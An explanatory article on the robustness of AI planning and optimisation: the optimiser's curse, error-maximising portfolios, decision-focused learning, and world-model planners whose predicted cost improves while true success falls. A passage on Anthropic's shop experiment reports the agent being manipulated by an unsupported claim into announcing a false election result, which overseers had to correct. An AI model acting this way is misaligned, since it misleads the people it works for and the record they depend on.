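# Robustness of AI planning and optimisation to shocks, distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

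## How an AI system arrives at a plan, and what can disturb it

Planning means choosing actions before taking them. Many planning systems use optimisation, which means they search a set of options for the one with the best score. The options may be delivery routes, purchase orders, the movements of a robot arm or the steps of a software task. The score comes from a model, a simplified description of how the world responds to each option, and no model is exactly right. Suppliers fail, demand drifts, and sometimes a person who would gain from a bad decision tries to cause one. A plan is robust if it keeps most of its value across a stated range of such changes, and brittle if a small change destroys much of that value.

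Companies already leave many decisions to such systems, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, Jordan Kass, who heads a division of the American freight broker C.H. Robinson, says its Planner software handles 92% of shipments autonomously. That figure covers only the division's "4PL" customers, which outsource all their logistics, so it cannot be applied to freight in general. C.H. Robinson (2026) says hundreds of AI agents handle pricing, planning and routing, but does not specify what kind of software they are. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reports the company's claims alongside the view of Thomas O'Connor, of the research firm Gartner, that AI is at the "peak of inflated expectations".

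As an example of an improvement, Kass describes a customer who ships three part-loads a week to the same destination and could send one full truck instead. This is probably cheaper, but a single breakdown would then delay the whole week's goods instead of a third of them.

### The parts of a planner

Suppose a hospital needs 100 units of some supply. Five suppliers each offer up to 100 units, at prices of 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 12, and all of them want payment in advance. With $x_i$ for the quantity ordered from supplier $i$ and $p_i$ for that supplier's price, the hospital's problem is to

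$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i \ge 100, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 100.$$

Buying a unit from any supplier other than the first costs at least 0.5 more, so the optimiser assigns all 100 units to the first, at a total cost of 1,000.

This example contains every part of a planner. The model of the world consists of the price list, the capacities and the assumption that ordered goods arrive. The objective is the total cost, and the constraints are the hospital's need and the suppliers' limits. The search procedure would normally be a linear-programming solver, which is standard software for problems in which costs and limits are weighted sums of the quantities. The plan is the list of quantities (100, 0, 0, 0, 0), and execution consists of paying for the order and waiting for delivery. This is the nominal plan, meaning the plan that is best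 if every input is exactly right. Its predicted value is 100 units for 1,000, but its true value depends on what actually arrives.

The solver has made no mistake; the trouble is in what the model left out. Its main constraint counts units ordered, whereas the hospital needs units delivered. If the first supplier takes the money and delivers nothing, the hospital is out 1,000 and has no stock, and the objective puts no cost on a shortage. The model also omits:

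- whether two of the suppliers depend on the same factory or port;
- whether every offer is genuine;
- whether the need might turn out to be 130 units;
- whether there would be time for a second order after the first one failed (recourse, in the language of the field).

Any of these could change which plan is best. Without them, a price gap of 0.5 per unit determines the entire order, and a gap of 0.01 would have produced the same order.

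### Four kinds of planner in use

The hospital's problem is one for the oldest kind of planner, a mathematical program that takes its inputs from records or forecasts. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, used this approach for much of the stock on its Tmall platform. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as "predict-then-optimize", in which software estimates a demand model from recent sales and standard optimisation tools then compute an order quantity for each product. Alibaba ran a computationally intensive search for imported goods and a cruder, faster one for the far more numerous domestic products, so "optimal" meant the best order that could be found with the computing power allotted.

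Alibaba has since replaced that system with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a decision rule by trial and error towards choices that score well. Here most of the searching happens before deployment. Training replays past demand through a simplified simulation of a warehouse and penalises both days out of stock and goods that sit too long on the shelf. What comes out is a rule that maps any situation to an order, and this rule is the plan. In the version that Alibaba deployed, a neural network sets a target stock level and the order follows by subtraction:

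$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock on hand and on its way},\ 0).$$

With a target of 500 and 420 units in the warehouse or in transit, the policy orders 80.

According to Xie and colleagues, several of whom work for Alibaba, by October 2025 the policy controlled all of the more than 1 million product-and-warehouse pairs that the company manages on Tmall. For the main rollout in April 2025, they simulated what the old system would have done under the actual delivery times. Compared with this simulation, the new policy cut the average time goods spent in stock by one day for imports and two days for domestic products, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out.

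The simulation used in training assumes that every order arrives after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that if real delivery times are highly random, a policy calibrated this way may hold too little stock. They defend the simplification because, in their experience, a simple model that trains well performs better than a more realistic one that trains poorly, and because the policy has worked in operation. That seems a fair argument for the conditions Alibaba has met so far, but it is weaker for new ones. To check that results stayed stable through retraining, they compared July and August of two successive years, choosing those months because they are calm, with no major promotions.

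The Alibaba case, in which a learned policy makes the whole decision, is also unusual. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems usually confine reinforcement learning to one component and keep the existing optimiser around it. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, for instance, the learned component estimates long-run values, which feed into the weights of an older matching method that assigns drivers to orders every two seconds. A planner of this kind can go wrong in either the learned component or the optimiser.

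The third kind of planner searches inside a world model. The term is used loosely, and World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) distinguishes renderers, simulators and planners that all go by that name. For planning, a world model is a learned predictor of an action's consequences, which the planner uses to try out actions before taking any. This approach has been deployed in data-centre cooling. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller that varies fan speeds and water flow at random within safe limits, learns a linear model of how the building responds, and then optimises a sequence of future settings on that model. It repeats the optimisation at each step, which takes extra computation but limits the damage from model errors and unexpected disturbances. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits this type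 of control with a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres and calls the result rigorously documented. The same paper is more cautious about an earlier and better-known claim that neural-network recommendations cut Google's cooling energy by 40%, because critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced.

Robotics researchers use the same loop with much larger models, and often search with the cross-entropy method. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), the planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 candidates without moving anything. Tian and colleagues record both the cost that the model predicts for the resulting plan and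 the cost that a simulator measures when the plan runs. These correspond to the predicted and true value in the hospital example.

In *ORD-WM* (2026), a system for handling objects, the robot executes only the first action of its planned sequence, then takes a new observation and searches again. Repeating the search after each action takes a lot of computation, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies the computing load as a major obstacle to running large world models in real time.

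Language-model agents are the fourth kind and the hardest to separate into components. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had a version of the language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's account of the first phase, the agent decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Its objective and constraints were a page of written instructions, including to make money and avoid bankruptcy. Its model of the world was what the language model had learned in training, plus the results of web searches and its own saved notes. It chose by generating text step by step, and nothing required it to list or score its options, so there was often no predicted value to compare with the outcome. In that phase the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and the shop sold them at a loss.

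Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, which used newer models and had shops in three cities. One of the most helpful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times with research tools before answering a request. Quoted prices and delivery times increased and became more realistic. The deployment involved real customers and money, but it was small, and a human still had to approve every purchase.

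### Shock, distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

The hospital's plan is to buy all 100 units from the first supplier. A fire at that supplier's plant the day after payment would be a shock, a sudden, large event that breaks a condition the plan depended on. If instead the supplier changes its haulage firm and only about 80 of every 100 units arrive from then on, that is distribution shift, a lasting difference between the conditions the model was built on and those in which it is now used. Every later order based on the old records will fall short by about a fifth, even though no single delivery looks like a disaster. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses in order to make the plan fail. For example, a fraudster who learns that the hospital always buys from the cheapest source could list the product at 9.9, collect 990 and ship nothing.

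The fire and the fraud have the same effect on the hospital's stock, but they relate differently to its plan. The fire would have happened whoever got the order, so records of past fires are some guide to the risk. The fraudster chose the false offer to suit the hospital's buying rule and would have made a different one under another rule, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the risk of fraud.

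Fresh data can correct for distribution shift better than for shocks or adversarial perturbations. Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which should pick up gradual changes in demand but cannot help with orders already placed. The distinction between shock and shift also depends on the time scale, since a port closure is a shock in its first week but part of normal conditions after a year.

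An agent that does well under ordinary conditions can still do badly against people who are trying to cause trouble, as happened in the office shop. Anthropic reports that in the second phase the agent became much better at good-faith business, with few loss-making weeks towards the end, but remained easy to fool. During a vote on a name for a second agent, which was to act as the shop's chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had backed one option. The agent believed him, then announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. These were playful colleagues testing 2025 models, and Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, so we can't infer from this episode how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

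### Brittle or merely suboptimal

Spending more protects the hospital only if it improves the outcome when something goes wrong. Suppose a purchasing clerk ignores the optimiser and orders all 100 units from the second supplier for 1,050. This plan is suboptimal because it costs 50 more than necessary, and it is as brittle as the optimiser's plan because the hospital still gets nothing if its one supplier fails.

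The office shop gives a real example of suboptimality when nothing had disturbed the plan. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. The agent said only that it would keep the request in mind, passing up the $85 difference.

To call a plan robust is to leave three things open until someone states them: against which changes, measured by what loss, and compared with which alternative. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a definition for AI agents that settles all three. They treat robustness as graceful decline in place of abrupt failure, and they score it as

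$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under the change}}{\text{success rate without it}},\ 1\right).$$

The changes are faults in the agent's tools, harmless alterations to its environment such as reordered data fields, and rewordings of the instructions. The loss is the drop in the agent's successes under these changes, as a share of its successes when undisturbed. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of scope, so a high score is not evidence that the agent is safe against an attacker.

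Dividing the number of tasks an agent completes under faults by the number it completes normally can make a less capable agent look more robust. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 under faults scores 0.75, while one that drops from 40 to 38 scores 0.95, even though the first completes more tasks in both conditions. Which agent is preferable depends on whether the user cares more about the drop or the number of tasks completed.

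Whether the hospital's order is robust also depends on the shock and on how loss is measured. If the first supplier raises its price to 10.4 before payment, buying everything there is still the cheapest plan and costs only 40 more, so the plan is robust to modest price changes. If that supplier fails after payment, the hospital receives none of the units it ordered, but a report that tracked only spending would show no loss because the bill is still 1,000. The optimiser's plan is 50 cheaper than the clerk's order and no more exposed to the failure of its one supplier. Spreading the order over several suppliers would cost more than 1,000, but some of it would still arrive if one of them failed.

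## Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

The hospital in the last section had an exact price list, but most planners have only estimates. Suppose late deliveries and damaged goods bring every supplier's real cost to 11 per usable unit. The hospital doesn't know this, and it estimates each of the five suppliers' costs with a random error whose standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) is 0.5. Each estimate is right on average, but the optimiser picks the lowest of the five, which averages 10.42. So on average the hospital budgets 1,042 for its 100 units and pays 1,100.

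Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the option that looks best should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Choosing introduces the bias, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated.

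### Where the disappointment comes from

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out for the case where higher values are better. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimated value. Write $i^*$ for the option with the highest estimate and $j$ for the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

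The left inequality holds because no option has a true value above $\mu_j$, and the right one because no estimate is above $V_{i^*}$. The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so $V_j - \mu_j$ averages zero. The gap between the predicted and true value of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever errors can give a worse option the highest estimate.

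Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all with a true value of exactly zero, and independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. For $n$ such options it is

$$\int v \; n \, F(v)^{n-1} f(v) \, dv,$$

where $f$ is the bell curve and $F(v)$ is the probability that a single estimate falls below $v$. The integrand covers the case in which one of the $n$ estimates lands at $v$ and all the others fall below it. With 10 options the result is 1.54, and with 100 it is about 2.51. Each extra option adds less than the one before, but the total keeps rising, so a planner that compares more options needs to discount its winner more heavily.

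Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal, because the estimates then differ only through noise. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. If the values are 2 apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The 2006 paper gave much smaller disappointments (0.22 for values 1 apart), which made the effect seem to fade faster than it does, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes those figures to an error in the simulation.

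Errors that the options share cause less overrating. If two options have equal true value, each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low, and the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. The winner is then overrated by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always have the same error, neither option gains an advantage from it, and the average overrating is zero. A wrong exchange rate that shifts all five suppliers' costs equally would make the hospital's budget wrong, but it would not favour any one supplier.

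A plan made of many small decisions doesn't average the overestimate away. Andrew Gelman explains why in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), using a tree in which chance leads to one of several branches and the planner then chooses between two options. If the two options on every branch are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the planner overrates each branch by 0.56 on average, and averaging over a thousand branches still gives 0.56. Gelman adds that the decisions need not be bad, even though the planner overstates their value.

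### Shrinking the estimates

That defence holds only if all the estimates are about equally noisy. Suppose now that suppliers' true costs differ, with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The hospital's regular supplier has a long delivery record, so its estimated cost of 10.5 has an error of only about 0.25. A newcomer has a lower estimated cost of 10, but there is so little evidence behind it that the error is about 1. The optimiser would pick the newcomer.

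Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the planner would have expected before seeing it. With a prior expectation $m$, a prior variance $\tau^2$ (the square of the standard deviation of the true values) and a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for option $i$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \alpha_i V_i + (1-\alpha_i)\, m, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

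The regular supplier's factor is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, which moves its cost from 10.5 to 10.6. The newcomer's is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, which moves its cost from 10 to 10.8, so the regular supplier is now the better choice. If the prior and the noise are right, the adjustment also removes the disappointment. Each adjusted figure is already the average true cost given the estimates, so using those estimates to choose a supplier adds no bias.

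In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the same two factors with 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large as the rest. Ranking by raw estimates put one of these noisy charities on top 93% of the time. When the leading noisy charity was compared with the leading well-evidenced one, the raw ranking placed the better of the two higher about 30% of the time, compared with about 75% for the adjusted ranking.

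In a simulation the right prior is known, but a real planner has to find one, which is Ben-Haim's main objection to the Bayesian repair. If true costs vary between the hospital's suppliers with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the newcomer's factor becomes 0.8 and its adjusted cost 10.2, against 10.5 for the regular supplier. A hospital that wrongly assumed 0.5 would adjust the newcomer's estimate too far and miss a real bargain. titotal points out that nobody directly observes the spread of true values or the spread of errors, and that a correction that ignores shared errors will overcorrect.

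One partial answer is to estimate the prior from many past cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments, combining a common scale with a separate factor for each experiment, so that some results shrink more than others. This helps more when a planner has made hundreds of similar decisions, such as reordering stock, than when it is making a decision for the first time. According to titotal, GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no general correction, partly because of these difficulties. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

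A simpler precaution is to estimate the chosen plan's value again with fresh data. Selection doesn't inflate an unbiased estimate that wasn't used to make the choice. This estimate comes after the choice, so planners can use it to correct the budget, but it doesn't show whether another option would have been better.

### Portfolios that maximise error

The problem gets worse when an optimiser can choose amounts as well as options, because it can then bet heavily on a small error. Investment portfolios are the best-studied case. In the standard method, mean-variance optimisation, the investor chooses the holdings $x$ to maximise

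$$x^\top \mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, x^\top \Sigma x,$$

where $\mu$ lists the expected returns, $\Sigma$ records how much the returns vary and move together, and $\gamma$ is the investor's dislike of risk. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main defect of this method is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, he wrote, it can do worse than dividing the money equally.

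In an example from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. Because the assets are identical in risk and expected return, the best split is half and half. Now suppose the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. For two equally volatile assets, the optimal holdings are proportional to $\mu_1 - 0.99\mu_2$ and $\mu_2 - 0.99\mu_1$, which are 1.08 and −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 635% and −535%, where the negative holding means selling borrowed shares. The optimiser treats the two assets as near-perfect substitutes with different returns, so on paper, selling one and buying the other earns a profit at little risk.

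The predicted return of this portfolio is about 14.4%, but its true expected return is still 8%, because both assets earn 8%. Its volatility is 26%, compared with 20% for an even split. A one-point error in one input caused both the overestimate of more than six points and the extra volatility.

DeMiguel and colleagues tested how much this matters with real data by comparing 14 optimising methods against equal weighting on seven sets of monthly returns. They estimated each method's inputs from the previous 120 months, recorded the resulting portfolio's return the next month, then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The table gives the monthly ratios for the plain mean-variance method on three of the datasets.

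| Dataset | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value, with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

No investor could have achieved the figures in the hindsight column, because the portfolio was chosen using the same months on which it was scored. Comparing the other two columns is fairer, and equal weights do better in all three rows. None of the 14 methods consistently beat equal weights.

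Several of those methods included corrections for estimation error. One shrank the expected returns towards a common value, much as Smith and Winkler recommend, but did only slightly better than no correction. DeMiguel and colleagues explain that it still relied too heavily on the estimated returns. Methods that minimised risk without using expected returns, and that ruled out selling borrowed shares, did much better. I take this as evidence that it is hard to shrink by the right amount, since shrinkage is sound in principle if the prior is right.

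They also worked out how much data the plain method would need. Let $S_*$ be the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and $S_{ew}$ that of equal weights, with $N$ assets and $M$ months of data. If only the expected returns are unknown, equal weights do better on average when

$$S_*^2 - S_{ew}^2 < \frac{N}{M}.$$

The left side is the gain from perfect optimisation, and the right side is the loss from estimation. With 25 assets and 120 months, the loss is 0.21, which is more than the optimised sector portfolio's squared ratio even with hindsight (0.15). The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), estimates the history required at around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, using values typical of US shares.

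The investment researcher Mark Kritzman called the phrase "error maximisation" hype in 2006, and Michaud replied in *Comment on: Kritzman* (2019) that Kritzman's paper consists of two examples. The case of the two identical assets suggests why people can disagree. The holdings are absurd, but the true expected return is unchanged and volatility rises moderately. Michaud himself thought that optimisation made better use of information than many ad hoc methods, and recommended adjusting its inputs and adding constraints. Share returns are also unusually hard to predict. A delivery company with years of travel-time data for the same roads should lose much less to estimation error, and equal weights would be a poor way to choose a route.

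### Training a forecast on the decisions it causes

Estimation errors do not all matter equally to a planner. In the predict-then-optimise procedure that Alibaba once used for its stock orders, engineers usually train the forecast to be as accurate as possible. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecast to make the resulting decisions cheap. If $c$ is the true list of costs, $\hat{c}$ the forecast and $w^*(\cdot)$ the plan that the optimiser returns for a given list, the loss to minimise is

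$$c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

the true cost of the plan chosen from the forecast minus the true cost of the plan that perfect knowledge would have chosen. Researchers call this difference regret.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial, uses a choice between two routes to show that a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. Suppose the second route will really cost 1.2. A driver given a forecast of 0.9 takes it and incurs 0.2 more than necessary, although the forecast is only 0.3 out. A forecast of 3 is 1.8 out, but the driver correctly takes the fixed-cost route. In Liu's plotted data, a driver relying on the straight line that best fits the costs would switch routes when the weather variable reaches 4, although the right point is about 1. A line that fits the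 data much worse gives a switching point close to the right one.

Training this way is awkward because a small change in the forecast usually leaves the plan unchanged, until at some threshold the plan jumps. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, and the usual training methods have no slope to follow. Researchers either substitute a smoother loss or alter the planning problem so that the plan changes gradually.

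Whether decision-focused training is worthwhile depends on the forecasting model. According to Liu, it can do better than ordinary forecasting when the model is too simple to represent the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The model will be wrong somewhere, and decision-focused training moves the errors to places where they don't change the plan. When the model can represent the true pattern, ordinary forecasting tends to learn faster from the same data, because decision-focused training ignores any information that doesn't change the plan. A company with a flexible model and plenty of data therefore has less reason to switch.

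Decision-focused training also doesn't make the planner's cost estimates more reliable. Liu's badly fitting line leads to good routes but predicts their costs poorly, so a company using it for routing would want a separate forecast for its budget.

In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) consider a planner with a large set of cost records, some of them corrupted, and a small set of clean ones. For each training record, they estimate how giving it more weight would move the forecasts for the clean cases towards or away from the point at which the plan changes. They then reduce the weight of records that push towards wrong plans and refit the forecast with its ordinary accuracy-based loss. This lowered regret on randomly generated linear programs and shortest-path problems. They expect it to help most when forecast errors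 often change the plan and the clean set is too small to train on alone. Their theoretical guarantees assume that the corrupted records are a random subset, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses which records to falsify.

A large shift in the data can leave the best plan unchanged. In Liu's example, the cost of the weather-dependent route rises by 5 in conditions where drivers already avoid it. Standard measures of distribution shift would show a large difference, but the best route stays the same. By the same logic, a small shift near the point where the best route changes could matter a lot but barely affect those measures.

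In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) study planning when costs keep changing. In each round, their system forecasts the costs, chooses a plan, observes the true costs and updates the forecasting model. They prove limits on its total regret, provided the best and second-best plans are rarely almost tied. In a simulated knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit), the system beat both ordinary forecasting and an earlier decision-focused method, whether or not conditions changed over time. Because the system updates its model only after observing the true costs, its first plan after an abrupt change still relies on the old forecast.

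## When more search makes the plan worse

The optimiser's curse makes a planner overstate the value of its plan, but it does not by itself make the plan worse. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the best estimate is still the best guess, and comparing more options usually helps. A learned world model's estimates are rarely equally noisy, because the model tends to be accurate in situations like those in its training data and can be badly wrong elsewhere. The longer a planner searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Past some point, the predicted value can keep rising while the true value falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or model exploitation when the errors are in a model of how the world responds to actions.

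### One planning loop, step by step

Tian and colleagues studied the effect on a simulated task called Wall, in which an agent must move between two rooms through a door. The planner receives a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal. The world model, DINO-WM, converts each picture into a list of numbers called features. It predicts the features that will follow from the current features and a block of five actions. A plan consists of five such blocks, and the planner scores it by how far its predicted outcome is from the goal picture.

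The search uses the cross-entropy method described earlier. In each of 30 rounds, the planner draws 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and refits the distribution to them. It then returns the centre of the final distribution as its plan.

A sequence can be kept because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and either way the refitting makes the next round resemble it. Suppose 6 of the 300 sequences are failures that the model gives the lowest costs. They make up 2% of the candidates but 20% of the 30 that are kept. If the next 300 candidates had the same mix, 60 would be such failures, enough to fill all 30 places. The real method fits a single bell curve to the kept sequences instead of copying their mix, but it drifts towards the model's errors for the same reason.

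Most benchmarks hide this drift because they report only whether the agent eventually reached the goal, after replanning along the way. Tian and colleagues instead ran the plan from every round of a single search in the simulator, always from the same starting point. On 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, success dropped to 0.28.

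They also executed 50 candidates from a single round to compare predicted with true costs. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

The decline was much smaller with a second world model, LeWM. Success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Averages like these can hide losses, because a planner may start solving some problems while it stops solving others. Tian and colleagues therefore took all the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved, and measured the share that the final plan failed. On Wall, the final plan failed 64 of 122 such problems, or 52%. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner,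 this share was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six. The measure is strict, since a problem counts as solved if the plan reached the goal in just one of 30 rounds, so the fall in the overall success rate on Wall is firmer evidence.

### Failed plans that look like good ones

One safeguard would be to discard plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for identifying such plans, using problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round. They measured how often each score rated a randomly chosen failed plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect score would do this every time, while random guessing would do it half the time.

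The predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, a common test for unfamiliar inputs, scored slightly below chance on both. The best of several other novelty scores reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. All these scores depend on the predicted future, which the planner has already selected because it looks like reaching the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

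Scores based on the actions themselves did a little better on Wall (up to 63%), because some failed plans there used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, nearly all the actions were already within that range, but the planner had combined them into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

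### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' repair compares the actions in a plan with the movements the model predicts for them. They train a small network on recorded data to infer what the agent did between two successive states. During planning, the network infers the actions between each pair of predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if these differ from the planned actions. They call this a round trip because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

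The network can recover only the sum of the five actions in a block. Five steps of one unit and a single step of five units followed by four pauses end in the same place, so the two states cannot distinguish them. With $\hat{z}_t$ for the predicted state before block $t$, $s(a_t)$ for the sum of the planned actions in that block and $g$ for the network, the mismatch over $H$ blocks is

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\| g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2 .$$

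The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus a multiple of $r$. It only ranks candidates against each other, so it doesn't have to identify every bad plan. The penalty helps if bad plans tend to have a larger mismatch than good ones, by enough to offset the lower costs the model wrongly predicts for them.

The table gives the success rate of the final plan from a single search, with and without the check. MPPI, a second planner, weights candidates by predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

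| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems later lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
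| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

All seven planners that lost many problems did better with the check, though for two of them the gain could have been chance. Success fell in five of the bottom six rows, and Tian and colleagues advise leaving such planners as they are. The check also suits some tasks better than others. On Reacher, the actions are torques on the joints of an arm, so their sum is a weaker guide to the resulting movement, and the gain was only 0.04.

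Stopping the search early helped the Wall planner less than the check did. Even stopping at round 11, the best round in hindsight, would have given a success rate of 0.56, compared with 0.76 for the check after all 30 rounds. Even with the check, the success rate fell to 0.65 when the search ran for 60 rounds, presumably because a longer search also finds bad plans that pass the check.

The Wall result, the most striking of the set, is due in large part to a fault in the training data. In the recorded pictures the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model further, success without any check rose to 0.82 and the share of lost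 problems fell from 52% to 5%. If someone can find the fault, repairing the data works at least as well as the check. But the faulty model's validation error was normal, so nobody would have noticed the fault from it.

All of these tasks are simulated. Counting lost problems requires executing a plan after every round from an identical starting point, which is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot. The damage may also be smaller in ordinary use than in the single-search tests. The replanning procedure released with the Wall task stops each search after 10 rounds, before success starts to decline, and the plain planner using it succeeds 88% of the time by its second plan (89% with the check). On Cube, however, the check raised success under replanning from 70% to 81%.

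### Why some reversals are almost unavoidable

If the trouble on Wall came largely from one data fault, a better model might seem to be the whole answer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that any realistic model is good enough to rule exploitation out entirely. It compares policies, including ones that choose actions at random with set probabilities. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the value that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

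$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi).$$

This means the first policy is better in reality, but the model ranks the second higher. The definition depends only on the order of the policies, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable in this sense.

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that allow small adjustments in every direction, such as the set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking, or all the policies have the same value either in the model or in reality.

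A policy sets the probability of each action in each situation. For any policy, one direction of change in these probabilities raises the true value fastest, and one direction raises the predicted value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the predicted value and lowers the true one. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair, which the model ranks in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the rankings must agree everywhere, because each value function is a ratio of two polynomials in the probabilities. An imperfect model will almost never match reality that closely.

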